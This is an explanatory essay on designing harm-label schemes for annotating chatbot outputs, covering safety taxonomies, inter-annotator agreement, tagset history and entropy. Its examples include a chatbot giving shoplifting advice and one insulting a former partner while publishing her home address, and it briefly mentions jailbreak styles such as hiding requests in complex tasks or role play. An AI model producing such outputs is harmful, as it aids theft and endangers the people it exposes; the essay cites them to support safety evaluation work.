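# Label Granularity in Human Annotation of AI Outputs for Safety

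## What annotators do and how label schemes differ

Data annotation means attaching labels to texts, images or other records so that people can count them and train models on them. In AI safety, the records are mostly outputs of language models, and a label indicates whether an output is acceptable and, often, what is wrong with it. A person who assigns labels is called an annotator, and a language model that does so is called an LLM annotator. Both choose from a label scheme, which is a set of labels with their definitions. In linguistics, a label scheme for marking words by part of speech is called a tagset.

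Label schemes differ in granularity, or how finely they divide what they describe. A coarse scheme may have two labels, safe and unsafe, while the fine-grained scheme in *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has 84. The scheme has to be chosen before annotation starts, and Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) warn in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* that this choice can significantly affect both the annotation and the models trained on it.

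### From policy to stored label

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of labelled questions and answers, gives the example of a user who asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot, answers with advice on choosing the items beforehand, distracting the staff and planning an escape route.

Labelling an output starts with a safety policy, the developer's statement of which outputs are acceptable. Li and colleagues built theirs from 204 provisions in public safety standards from the European Union, the United States, China and elsewhere. An LLM merged and expanded the provisions into labels, and safety experts revised the draft. Each label's specification gives its definition, the principles behind it, the behaviours that violate it and those it permits.

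A policy rarely settles individual cases. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) gives the example of a ban on "offensive language", which leaves open whether a teacher who quotes such language breaks the rule. The label scheme defines which labels exist, and the annotation guidelines have to fill such gaps by explaining, with instructions and examples, when each label applies. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, annotators have the narrower task of checking a text against one explicit rule. Li and colleagues use an LLM to write a separate checklist for each prompt. The checklists list an average of 4.5 possible harms, each with exemptions such as a refusal or a neutral explanation of a concept.

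In BeaverTails, the annotator then reads the question and answer together and checks the pair against 14 harm categories. The pair is safe only if it poses no risk under any of them. The shoplifting advice clearly falls under "Financial Crime, Property Crime, Theft", so the pair is unsafe. If the answer had been a refusal, the pair would have been safe. The annotator records a judgement on each category, an overall verdict and a confidence score from 0 to 3. In the larger release of the dataset, each pair received an average of 3.34 annotations from different people, who did not always agree. Majority voting was the usual way to resolve disagreements in the publications that Klie and colleagues reviewed. The alternative is adjudication, in which someone such as a senior annotator makes a further, authoritative decision.

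### Three uses of the same label

The stored label can help train a guard model, a classifier that flags unsafe prompts or responses. Ji and colleagues trained one on the BeaverTails question-answer pairs. Because it classifies each answer in the context of its question, it can allow a harmful question with a harmless answer, whereas a filter on prompts alone would block the question. If the labels include categories as well as a verdict, an operator can also block some kinds of content and allow others.

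A second use of human judgements is to train a reward model, which learns to score outputs so that the scores can be used to train another model. For BeaverTails, annotators ranked several answers to the same question, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The reward model R was trained on the helpfulness rankings. It models the probability that people prefer answer *a* to answer *b* as σ(R(*a*) − R(*b*)), where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A separate cost model was trained on the harmlessness rankings. Because even the best of four answers may be dangerous, its training also used the safe/unsafe labels, pushing the cost above zero for unsafe question-answer pairs and below zero for safe ones. On test data, the sign of the cost matched the label 95.62% of the time, but the cost model reproduced the annotators' rankings only 74.37% of the time.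 The chatbot is then trained to give answers with high reward and low cost. The shoplifting advice could get a good score from the reward model because it is detailed and to the point, but a bad one from the cost model.

Developers also use labels to measure how often a system misbehaves. They give several systems the same prompts, label the answers and report the unsafe share. Ji and colleagues did this for four chatbots with 140 prompts, ten for each BeaverTails category. Li and colleagues tested 11 models and found unsafe rates from 2% to 33% on their basic prompts. On a harder set, which hides the harmful request inside a complicated task, eight of the 11 exceeded 40%. Companies also measure their own models this way. In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, from October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its model fell short of the desired behaviour 65% to 80% less often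 than before across a range of mental health topics. OpenAI judged the responses against its own taxonomies, so the size of the improvement depends on how those taxonomies define the desired behaviour as well as on the model.

### Four meanings of "finer"

A designer can make a scheme finer by adding categories. BeaverTails has 14, and *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor with 19.

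A scheme can draw subtler distinctions without adding labels. One with only two labels, "uses a slur" and "quotes a slur", may require harder decisions than a long list of clearly different categories such as animal abuse and copyright. The move to 19 categories brought more labels and some subtler distinctions. BeaverTails had one category for financial crime, property crime and theft, while PKU-SafeRLHF has economic crime and white-collar crime, two labels that correlate at 0.55. Ji and colleagues report a trade-off between the granularity of the categories and their orthogonality, meaning how independent they are of one another. The correlation does not show that annotators confused the two labels, since some crimes, such as embezzlement, clearly fit both.

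Scales can have more steps. PKU-SafeRLHF grades unsafe pairs on three severity levels. Minor harm is brief and needs no outside help, moderate harm usually breaks the law and calls for professional or government intervention, and severe harm affects whole groups and takes national or international resources to repair. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), which concerns unsafe reasoning by models that handle images and text, uses 0 for safe, 0.5 for potentially harmful and 1 for harmful. The 0.5 score covers two rather different cases: answers that show intent to help with harm but lack concrete steps, and benign advice that somebody could misuse.

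Finally, the unit of annotation, the stretch of text that one label covers, can be shorter. BeaverTails labels a question and its answer as one unit. BabelSafe and *PL-Guard* (2025), a Polish benchmark, label them separately, so a question labeled dangerous can have an answer labeled harmless. Oesterling and colleagues note that some annotators may judge the whole exchange even when the instructions ask only about the response. For agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps, the unit varies more widely, from one tool call to an entire run. *AgentAtlas* (2026) argues that judging only the final answer is most misleading when the failure occurs partway through the run, and cites earlier work that looks for the first step from which a failed run could not recover.

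### Flat, hierarchical, multi-label and faceted schemes

Schemes with the same number of labels can still differ in structure. Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a former partner, and the chatbot insults her and gives out her home address. The labels below are invented.

| Scheme | What the annotator does | Label for this response |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Picks one label from one list | Privacy violation |
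| Hierarchical | Picks one label from a tree | Harm to individuals → privacy violation → home address |
| Multi-label | Picks every label that applies | Privacy violation; insult |
| Faceted | Answers several separate questions | Topic: privacy. Severity: moderate |

The flat scheme loses the insult, which may not matter if such overlaps are rare. PL-Guard chose a flat scheme because 99% of its items had only one hazard. However, Llama Guard, an existing guard model, assigned the labels behind that figure before the human annotators made their own, so the figure describes the classifier's output at least as much as the texts. The BeaverTails annotators could mark several categories and often did. Hate speech and discrimination correlate at 0.408 in their labels.

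Multi-label schemes let annotators record every category an item fits. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) used one for reports of trouble with AI coding assistants because many incidents involved more than one kind of failure. Multiple labels make results somewhat awkward to count because category shares can add up to more than 100% and two annotators can agree on one label for an item but differ on another.

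A hierarchy of labels lets the reader choose the level of detail after annotation. Li and colleagues group 84 labels under 34 broader ones, and group those under 11. Two annotators who choose different labels at the lowest level may still agree at a higher one.

Facets are independent questions about the same item. *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent runs, labels each run safe or unsafe, then labels the unsafe ones by where the risk came in (8 options), how the agent failed (14) and what harm followed (10). On a flat list, "malicious web page", "unauthorised action" and "privacy leak" might all fit one run, since they answer different questions. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) uses the same three facets and makes the same objection to flat lists. *AgentAtlas* replaces a single failure label with separate labels for the kind of mistake and its consequence.

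Facets also produce many distinct labels from few options. ATBench's 32 options allow 1,120 combinations, though many of these may rarely occur because answers to logically separate questions can be correlated in practice. ATBench also records only the main answer to each question, so if a run does two kinds of harm, one still goes unrecorded. Schemes can also combine the four structures. PKU-SafeRLHF, for example, uses a multi-label list of harms with a severity facet.

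### Agreement, kappa and alpha

Whatever the scheme, its users need to know whether two people would apply it alike. Agreement is the share of items to which independent annotators give the same label. Take 100 chatbot responses, each labelled by annotators A and B. A confusion matrix shows how often one annotator's label met each of the other's:

| | B: safe | B: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A: safe** | 86 | 4 |
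| **A: unsafe** | 4 | 6 |

They agree on 92 of the 100, so observed agreement is 0.92. But both call nine responses in ten safe, and two people who did that at random would agree most of the time anyway. Both would say "safe" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both "unsafe" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which makes chance agreement 0.82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

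Here kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.56. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. The modest 0.56 is consistent with the matrix, which shows that both annotators used the rare label, unsafe, for only six of the 14 responses that at least one of them called unsafe.

A dataset with lower raw agreement can therefore have a higher kappa. BeaverTails annotators agreed on whether to label an item safe or unsafe 81.68% of the time, and about 55% of the dataset is unsafe. If every annotator used the two labels in those proportions, chance agreement would be about 51% and kappa would be about 0.63.

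Klie and colleagues strongly discourage relying on raw agreement, partly because it also depends on how many labels there are. Merging two categories can never lower raw agreement, but it can raise or lower kappa. James (2026) points out in *Counting on Consensus* that when one label dominates, kappa can be low even though annotators agree on nearly everything. It makes sense to report both raw agreement and kappa, along with the label counts.

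Agreement figures also differ in whom they compare. The 81.68% for BeaverTails compares crowdworkers with one another, while *BabelSafe* reports an almost identical 81.6% for agreement between annotators and the benchmark's own reference labels. Specialists also disagree. Those who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI agreed 71% to 77% of the time, according to The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025). Even perfect agreement would not prove the labels right, because annotators can misread a guideline in the same way.

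Cohen's kappa compares two annotators and treats every disagreement as equally bad. Krippendorff's alpha is the usual choice for larger groups and for ordered scales, and it can handle missing labels. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The user decides how much weight each kind of disagreement gets. If the weight grows with the square of the distance, "minor" against "severe" on a three-step scale counts four times as much as "minor" against "moderate". Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, consider weighted measures more appropriate for many annotation tasks, but concede that the results are even harder to interpret.

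### The central question

The invented examples in later sections share one setting. A developer has 10,000 chatbot responses, 1,000 of them unsafe, and must decide how fine the labels should be. The developer has a limited budget and wants to use the same labels to train a guard model and a reward model and to estimate the misbehaviour rate reliably. With only safe and unsafe labels, all 1,000 unsafe examples fall in one category. Divided evenly, they would give about 71 examples per category with 14 categories and about 12 with 84. Real harms are unevenly distributed; Ji and colleagues found child abuse and animal abuse underrepresented even among hundreds of thousands of annotations. If two annotators labelled all 10,000 responses and disagreed as often as A and B, they would disagree on whether 800 of them were safe, not counting disagreements about the type or severity of harm.

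## Deciding which distinctions to record

Decades before anyone labelled chatbot responses, linguists had to decide how fine their labels should be. In part-of-speech tagging, annotators mark each word of a text as a noun, a verb and so on, and whoever designs the tagset decides how many kinds of noun and verb to distinguish. The Brown Corpus, a collection of English texts from the 1960s, had 87 simple tags. Later English tagsets were larger, with about 135 tags for the Lancaster-Oslo/Bergen Corpus, about 165 for a research group at Lancaster and 197 for the London-Lund Corpus of Spoken English. Their designers' ideal was to have a separate code for every class of words that behaves differently in grammar.

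### Leaving out what a program can derive

Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz (1993), in *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English*, instead reduced the number of distinctions. For the Penn Treebank, a corpus of over 4.5 million words of American English, they cut the Brown tagset to 36 part-of-speech tags, plus 12 for punctuation and currency symbols. They intended the corpus partly as training material for statistical programs, which learn little about a tag that rarely occurs.

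A key step in simplifying the Brown Corpus tagset for the Penn Treebank was to drop distinctions that a reader can recover from the word itself. The Brown Corpus gives *sings*, *has*, *does* and *is* four different tags, but the Penn Treebank tags them all VBZ, because anyone who wants only the forms of *be* can search for those words. For the same reason, the Penn Treebank tags reflexive pronouns such as *myself* as personal pronouns.

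Users can recover other distinctions from the structure of the sentence. *Before* is a preposition in "before lunch" and a subordinating conjunction in "before we left", but it has the tag IN in both. The parse tree, a diagram of how words group into phrases, shows whether a noun phrase or a clause comes next. However, after the project's first three years, only a little more than half of the corpus had parse trees. Users who needed the distinction in the rest had to parse the sentences first.

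The word *to* is harder to handle because it has its own tag, TO, whether it introduces a verb ("to leave") or a place ("to Paris"), and the word alone doesn't show which use is meant. When Petrov, Das and McDonald (2011) converted the Penn tags to a common set of 12 in *A Universal Part-of-Speech Tagset*, they had to class every *to* as a particle, even when it was a preposition.

A smaller tagset also gives annotators fewer chances to be inconsistent. In the Brown Corpus, *there* and *now* are always tagged as adverbs, but *here* and *then* are sometimes tagged as adverbs and sometimes as "nominal adverbs", even in identical contexts. The Penn Treebank has no nominal adverb tag. But Marcus and colleagues also split the Brown tag for the bare form of a verb, because they wanted the tags to reflect a word's role in the sentence. *Sing* therefore has one tag in "they sing" and another in "to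 sing".

*Tagset Reduction Without Information Loss* (Brants, 1995) gives a formal test for whether the original tags can be recovered after a merger. Two tags may be merged only if no word in the lexicon can carry both. For example, if no word is both a comparative and a superlative adjective, merging those two tags loses nothing, because the merged tag on *easier* can only mean comparative. Brants applied the test to the 424 tags of the Susanne Corpus and kept merging pairs until every further merger lowered the accuracy of a tagger, a program that assigns tags automatically. Two runs removed 33 and 31 tags, each less than 8% of the tagset, with no loss of information and no significant change in accuracy.

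Safety annotation projects should not pay people to record what a program can derive. Software can fill in a response's length, its language, the model that wrote it and whether it contains a web address. It can also derive some labels from others, such as the overall verdict in BeaverTails, which follows from the 14 category judgements. Asking annotators for the verdict anyway adds little work and may be worthwhile as a check on them.

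The derivation has to be reliable. A word list can find slurs in a response, but it can't show whether the chatbot is using a slur or quoting one, so a person still has to judge that.

### Testing smaller tagsets

Each remaining distinction takes effort to record, and it is harder to say which are worth keeping. Many builders of taggers in the 1990s thought smaller tagsets gave better accuracy. *Tagset Design and Inflected Languages* (Elworthy, 1995) tested this on 300,000 words of Swedish and 100,000 words each of French and English.

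All three corpora already had detailed tags. Elworthy made smaller tagsets by merging tags throughout a corpus, for instance by giving masculine and feminine nouns the same tag. He then retrained and retested the tagger. For Swedish and French he tested all 16 combinations of keeping or dropping four distinctions, and for English he tested 11 tagsets.

The tagger was a hidden Markov model, which uses two sets of frequencies from the training text: how often each word has each tag, and how often one tag follows another. Given a new sentence, it picks the sequence of tags that these frequencies make most probable. Elworthy measured accuracy on ambiguous words and on words that had not occurred in training, leaving out the easy words that had only one possible tag.

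| Words tested | Larger tagset | Smaller tagset |
|---|---|---|
| English, ambiguous | 89.56% (153 tags) | 85.42% (95 tags) |
| French, ambiguous | 94.43% (87 tags) | 96.34% (62 tags, no gender) |
| Swedish, ambiguous | 92.02% (194 tags) | 91.52% (86 tags) |
| English, unknown | 46.49% (153 tags) | 55.11% (95 tags) |
| French, unknown | 45.74% (87 tags) | 50.58% (62 tags, no gender) |
| Swedish, unknown | 23.42% (194 tags) | 47.85% (86 tags) |

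There is no single trend because merging tags has opposite effects. It leaves fewer decisions to make and more words with only one possible tag. But a tagger also uses each tag as evidence about the next. If the tags for determiners and nouns show number, the tagger can learn that a singular determiner usually comes before a singular noun. Merging the singular and plural tags removes that clue.

Which effect is larger depends on the distinction. In French, gender accounted for nearly all the difference in accuracy. Two of the French tagsets had 51 tags each, and accuracy on ambiguous words was 94.36% with gender and 96.14% without it. Dropping number, person or the special tags for auxiliary verbs hardly changed the score. In English, accuracy fell as tags were removed, but it was still 88.48% with 106 tags, so most of the loss came from removing the last 11.

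For unknown words, meaning those it had no record of, the tagger considered every tag in the open classes, such as nouns and verbs, so a large tagset gave it more wrong answers to choose from. This was partly a weakness of the tagger, since checking seven surface features, such as capital letters and word endings, raised accuracy on unknown words by 15% to 20% in a variant of the English version.

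The scores are not quite comparable, because Elworthy scored each version of the tagger against its own tagset. Part of the French gain comes from no longer counting gender errors. This makes the English result more striking, because the tagger did worse on what should have been an easier task.

In Spanish, tagset size made almost no difference to accuracy. Sánchez León and Nieto Serrano (1995), in *Development of a Spanish Version of the Xerox Tagger*, trained a tagger of the same type with 466 tags and with 174. At its best, each version made 790 errors on the test text, an accuracy of 91.51%. The larger tagset gave more detail without lowering accuracy, although training took longer.

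Elworthy concluded that designers should choose the tags that the application needs and not try to suit the tagger.

### Labelling finely and merging later

Elworthy suggested using a large tagset for annotation by hand, since a user can always reduce it to a smaller one later. Expanding a small tagset usually means reading the texts again.

Laporte (2007), in *In memoriam Maurice Gross*, reports that Gross, a French linguist, also warned against small tagsets. Most researchers kept to them from the 1990s on because programs could not yet resolve finer ambiguities, such as the two senses of *missed* in "John missed his daughter" and "John missed the target". Laporte objects that this severely limited research into resolving those ambiguities. The paper is a tribute and offers no experiment on the point, but the argument is reasonable, since nobody can study a distinction in a corpus that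 doesn't record it.

Petrov and colleagues provide some evidence that fine labels can be useful even to people who only want coarse ones. They took 25 treebanks in 22 languages, with between 11 and 294 tags each, and mapped every tagset onto the same 12 classes. For each treebank, they trained one tagger on the 12 classes and another on the original tags, then converted the second tagger's output to the 12 classes. Training on the original tags gave higher accuracy in 20 treebanks and the same accuracy in the other five. In English, it raised accuracy from 96.8% to 97.7%, which is over a quarter fewer errors. This comparison is fairer than Elworthy's because both taggers were scored on the same 12 classes.

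Petrov and colleagues' explanation is that a sequence of coarse tags contains less information about which tag comes next. Separate chatbot responses don't form such a sequence, and the label on one usually doesn't help in labelling another. Finer safety labels would therefore have to improve a guard model in some other way, which is a question for newer experiments on training.

Elworthy himself raises the main objection to fine labelling, which is that a large tagset increases the cognitive load on annotators, who may then make more mistakes. His experiment could not detect this, and neither could those of Brants or of Petrov and colleagues, because they all used a program to merge tags in corpora that already had fine labels. None of them gave new annotators the small tagset to see whether they applied it more accurately. The experiments are therefore good evidence about what to do with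 existing fine labels, but weaker evidence for collecting new ones.

### How much information a finer label adds

Information theory offers a way to weigh the extra detail against the extra mistakes. The entropy of a label, written H, measures how uncertain someone is about the label before seeing it, and so how much they learn by seeing it. For labels with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

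The unit is the bit. One bit is the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely.

Claude Shannon, who introduced this use of entropy in his *Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), required that splitting a choice into two successive choices leave the total entropy unchanged. Suppose three options have probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. One can choose among all three at once, or toss a coin between the first option and the other two, and then, if the first is not chosen, choose between the other two with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The second choice has 0.92 bits but arises only half the time, so it adds 0.46. The total is 1.46 bits either way.

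A fine label that sits under a coarse one is also a pair of successive choices, so

H(fine) = H(coarse) + H(fine given coarse)

If 10% of the developer's 10,000 responses are unsafe, the safe/unsafe label has an entropy of −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1), or 0.47 bits per response. Dividing the unsafe responses into ten equally common categories adds 0.33 bits per response, because the category of an unsafe response carries log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits but only one response in ten has a category. The total is 0.80 bits per response.

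The categories add the most information when unsafe responses are spread evenly across them. If one category held 55% of the unsafe responses and the other nine held 5% each, the categories would add only 0.24 bits.

These figures also assume that annotators make no mistakes. Suppose they always get safe or unsafe right, but choose the wrong category for 30% of unsafe responses, with the errors spread evenly over the other nine categories. Someone who sees the label is then still unsure of the true category, by

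−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ (0.3/9) = 1.83 bits

The label therefore provides 3.32 − 1.83 = 1.49 bits for each unsafe response, or 0.15 bits per response over the whole dataset. That is less than half of the 0.33 bits that error-free labels would provide, even though 70% of the categories are right.

Five broader classes, each combining two of the ten categories, would provide at most 0.23 bits of information per response. If annotators could apply them with 95% accuracy, they would provide 0.19 bits. They would be more informative than the ten-category labels at any accuracy above about 87%.

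Finer questions can get only so much information out of people. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, Miller (1956) reports that listeners identifying tones by pitch conveyed at most about 2.5 bits, equivalent to identifying about six tones without error, however many tones the experimenter used. Harms differ in more ways than tones do, so the limit of six does not carry over to harm categories.

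If errors are spread at random, the developer cannot fix the problem by collecting the ten categories and merging them into five afterwards. A wrong choice lands on the true category's partner only one time in nine, so merging raises accuracy from 70% to just 73%, well short of 95%. The merged labels carry 0.10 bits of information, less than the 0.15 before merging. Merging only uses labels that already exist, so it can lose information about the responses but never add any. Asking an easier question can add information, because annotators go back to the response and may answer more accurately.

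Assuming that errors are random is pessimistic, however, because an annotator is more likely to confuse fraud with theft than with animal abuse. An annotator who hesitates between two similar categories has still ruled out most of the others. Suppose annotators again choose the right category 70% of the time, but choose the category most similar to it 25% of the time and one of the other eight only 5% of the time. The ten-category labels now carry 0.21 bits.

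| Question asked | Annotators' errors | Bits as collected | Bits after merging to five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten categories | 30%, spread evenly | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Ten categories | 25% partner, 5% elsewhere | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Five classes | 5%, spread evenly | 0.19 | 0.19 |

All the figures in the table are averages over the 10,000 responses and come on top of the 0.47 bits for safe or unsafe.

With paired errors, labelling finely and merging later works as Elworthy hoped. Merging gives the developer exactly the five-class labels that the easier question would have produced, and the finer labels are available until then to anyone who can use them. Annotators with only five classes would have to be right more than 97% of the time to match the finer labels' 0.21 bits. But the advantage over the easier question is only 0.02 bits per response, which might not be worth much extra time. The developer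 can run a pilot to find out which pattern of errors a particular scheme produces.

### Would anyone act differently?

Entropy does not measure how much a distinction matters. Suppose ten of the 1,000 unsafe responses contain workable instructions for building a weapon. Separating them from the other 990 adds only 0.008 bits per response. Dividing the unsafe responses by whether their word count is odd or even would add about 0.1 bits, even though that distinction is useless.

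A better test for each proposed distinction is whether anyone would act differently on it. This is close to Elworthy's advice to choose tags for the application, but it asks for a particular person and a particular decision. "It would help us understand the data" is not enough. The developer might go through a list of proposals like this (the cases are invented):

| Proposed distinction | What would change | Decision |
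|---|---|---|
| Encouraging self-harm or violence against others | The chatbot should offer a crisis line in one case and refuse in the other | Record it |
| Using or quoting a slur | The policy forbids only the first | Record it |
| Economic or white-collar crime | Nothing, since the guard model blocks both and the developer reports one figure for them | Use one category |
| English or Polish | The developer checks the guard model in each language | Leave it to a program |
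| Polite or curt refusal | Nothing at present, but somebody may want to study tone | Leave it out for now |

Another organization can reach a different decision on the same proposal. For example, a bank that offers a chatbot to its staff may well give white-collar crime a separate label.

A distinction can also pass the test and still require too much work. The first Spanish tagset of Sánchez León and Nieto Serrano marked nouns for time, place, measurement, number and organisation. Somebody could surely have used all of these, but they required so much manual correction that only measurement remained.

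Possible future uses, as in the last row of the table, are harder to judge. Gross's warning applies here, since users do discover needs that the designer did not foresee. But almost any distinction might be useful to somebody one day, and a scheme that recorded them all would be unusable. It helps to consider how much rereading would be needed to add a distinction later. If the developer wants to divide the unsafe responses more finely, annotators have to reread 1,000 texts. If the new distinction concerns safe responses, such as polite and curt refusals, they may have to reread 9,000, unless a program can find the refusals first. It is therefore less risky to postpone a doubtful distinction among the unsafe responses than one among the safe ones.

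## Dividing unsafe outputs into categories

A developer who wants to record the type of harm can start from a published list. These lists range from about a dozen categories to more than 300, but the counts are hard to compare because in some schemes annotators choose among the categories, and in others researchers assign the category before anyone reads an output.

### Published lists

BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF are used mainly to train guard models and reward models. Human annotators assign the categories in both datasets, but for PKU-SafeRLHF they also saw a label proposed by GPT-4, with its reasoning. Ji and colleagues added this step because purely manual labels had been inconsistent even after the annotators were extensively trained. They report higher consistency, though some of the increase may come from annotators deferring to the same GPT-4 label.

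*Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes 34,248 prompts and conversations for training guard models. Its scheme has 12 core categories, such as harassment, threats and privacy, and nine "fine-grained" ones that don't subdivide the 12. Some of the nine cover other topics, such as malware and copyright, while "illegal activity" and "immoral/unethical" are broader than most of the core categories. At least three people labelled each item, choosing one or more categories, and they agreed about 74% of the time. However, they judged each conversation as a whole. If they found it unsafe, three LLMs voted on whether the response itself was harmful, and a harmful response received every category that any of the three had named.

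MLCommons, a consortium with members from companies and universities, publishes a list of hazards for benchmarking. Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren (2025), in *AILuminate*, introduced version 1.0 of its benchmark, and Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026), in *SalamahBench*, still used the version 1.0 categories in September 2026 to test Arabic chatbots. There are 12:

- violent crimes
- non-violent crimes
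- sex-related crimes
- child sexual exploitation
- indiscriminate weapons
- suicide and self-harm
- hate speech
- specialized advice
- privacy
- intellectual property
- defamation
- sexual content

According to Abdelnasser and colleagues, the guard model Llama Guard 4 follows the same taxonomy. They dropped the specialized advice category because, under the MLCommons guidelines, medical or legal advice may count as safe if it includes a recommendation to see a professional, and they judged that current guard models could not check this reliably.

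Other benchmarks divide harms much more finely. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) use 44 classes in four broad domains to test which harmful requests a chatbot refuses. They had GPT-4 sort the prompts of ten earlier datasets into these classes, and wrote new prompts where a class had fewer than ten. People then made over 7,000 judgements, but only on whether a response fulfilled or refused the request. *AIR-Bench 2024* has 314 risks, taken from eight government regulations and 16 company policies and grouped into 45 broader categories. Its tests are also built from the list of risks, so nobody has to sort responses into 314 classes.

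| Scheme | Categories | Main use | Overlaps | Who or what sets the category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 14 | Training | Mark all that apply | Annotators |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 19 | Training | Mark all that apply | Annotators, with GPT-4's suggestions |
| AEGIS 2.0 | 12 core, 9 added | Training | Several allowed | Annotators for conversations, LLMs for many responses |
| MLCommons list in SalamahBench | 12, of which 11 used | Benchmarking | One per prompt | Labels from earlier datasets, checked by LLMs and people |
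| SORRY-Bench | 44 | Benchmarking | One per prompt | Prompt design |
| *AIR-Bench 2024* | 314 | Benchmarking | Risk fixed in advance | Prompt design |

Fine-grained classes let a benchmark's users exclude requests they consider acceptable, such as requests for legal advice. Most of the models that Xie and colleagues tested gave legal advice, and only Gemini-1.5-flash consistently refused, whereas nearly all of them refused requests related to harassment. But with ten basic prompts per class, a single response changes the class's score by ten percentage points. The class also describes the request rather than the output. If a chatbot insulted the user while refusing to help with a theft, the prompt's class would not show the insult.

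### One response under three schemes

Suppose a user asks for a post about a former partner, and the chatbot writes one that calls her pathetic and gives her home address. Going by the published category names and definitions, an annotator would probably label it as follows:

| Scheme | Labels |
|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Insulting behavior; privacy violation |
| AEGIS 2.0 | Harassment; privacy |
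| MLCommons | Privacy |

No category in the MLCommons list covers the insult. Hate speech has to concern a protected attribute, such as religion, and defamation has to be verifiably false, which "pathetic" is not. If the chatbot had left out the address, the post would fall outside all 12 categories. The number of categories in a list gives little idea of what it covers. AEGIS 2.0 also has 12 core categories, but one of them covers the insult, and a second, for profanity, applies if the insult contains a swear word.

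In the post, the two labels describe different harms, and both are worth having. Labels can also overlap because two definitions cover the same harm. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a user asks how to bribe a government official, and the chatbot suggests paying through an intermediary. This question-answer pair has three labels: economic crime, white-collar crime and privacy violation. The two crime labels both refer to the bribe. Annotators who may select every label that applies can also easily select too many. The privacy label is hard to justify here, since the answer discloses nobody's personal information.

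Annotators also may not follow the category definitions. PKU-SafeRLHF defines violence to include psychological and emotional abuse, although it has a separate category for psychological harm. In the labels, violence correlates at 0.33 with physical harm but at only 0.03 with psychological harm. Most annotators seem to have interpreted "violence" as physical violence.

Insults and privacy violations rarely occur together in the same dataset, with a correlation of −0.11. This may be weak evidence about real conversations, because LLMs wrote most of the prompts for one category at a time. A developer who labels real traffic may well find more overlap between categories.

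### Choosing a single label

Single labels are simpler to count, but annotators need to know which harm to choose when an output contains more than one. Otherwise one annotator will label a post as an insult and another will label the same post as a privacy violation, without either making a mistake.

When several categories fit an output, the usual remedy is to rank the categories in order of precedence and use the highest-ranked one that fits. The developer might rank privacy above insults because a published address can bring strangers to the woman's door. Annotators can also choose the category by using ratings. One of the datasets that Abdelnasser and colleagues converted to the MLCommons list had scores for eight kinds of harm on every prompt. They removed a general "toxicity" score that did not stand for any specific harm, then kept only the kind with the highest score.

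A fixed order makes annotators more consistent but distorts the counts. Suppose 120 of the developer's 1,000 unsafe responses contain an insult, 80 reveal private information, and 30 of these do both.

| Rule | Insults | Privacy violations |
|---|---|---|
| Mark all that apply | 120 | 80 |
| One label, privacy first | 90 | 80 |
| One label, insults first | 120 | 50 |

Reversing the order would reduce the reported privacy violations by more than a third, even if the chatbot stayed the same. Without an order, two annotators who each chose between the two labels at random would disagree on about 15 of the 30 mixed responses.

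Letting annotators mark every label that applies avoids this, but they have to consider the whole list instead of stopping at the first category that fits. If they overlook a second harm, the data look the same as if there had been none. A workable compromise is to require a main label and allow additional ones.

A follow-up question can also separate closely related categories. Abdelnasser and colleagues had LLM judges first assign prompts to one broad sexual category. The judges then reviewed those prompts again, with special instructions for distinguishing sexual content, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation. Human annotators could work the same way and would need the detailed definitions only for responses placed in the broad category.

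### What ends up in "other"

Most lists need a category for harms that fit nowhere else. In AEGIS 2.0, annotators who chose "other" either picked from a set of more candidate categories or described the hazard in their own words, and they also gave an explanation. Ghosh and colleagues later standardized these answers into the nine additional categories.

Xie and colleagues used the label "others" to revise their list of classes before building the benchmark. Whenever GPT-4 could not place a prompt from an earlier dataset, four of the researchers read it and discussed whether to add a class or divide an existing one. They repeated this until all four agreed that the list needed no more changes.

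Xie and colleagues split the vague category "illegal activities" into classes such as fraud and animal-related crimes, partly because the law varies. Hate speech, for instance, can be a crime in Germany but often has constitutional protection in the United States. AEGIS 2.0 did the opposite and added "illegal activity" as a new category, although it already had categories for criminal planning, illegal weapons and controlled substances. Sorting free-text answers into such a broad category makes "other" smaller but adds little information about the harms.

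A growing "other" class often means that the list lacks a category, perhaps because users have found a new way to misuse the chatbot. It can also mean that annotators find the existing definitions unclear and choose "other" to avoid a hard decision, in which case the definitions need improving. Reading a sample of the responses labeled "other" should show which cause applies.

Sometimes the categories divide the material by the wrong property. When Abdelnasser and colleagues converted X-Safety, a multilingual dataset, 10 of its 14 categories ended up in "others". X-Safety mixes types of harm with styles of attack, such as asking the chatbot to play a role, and role play can lead to any harm on the MLCommons list. More harm categories would not have helped, because the style of an attack is a separate property from the type of harm.

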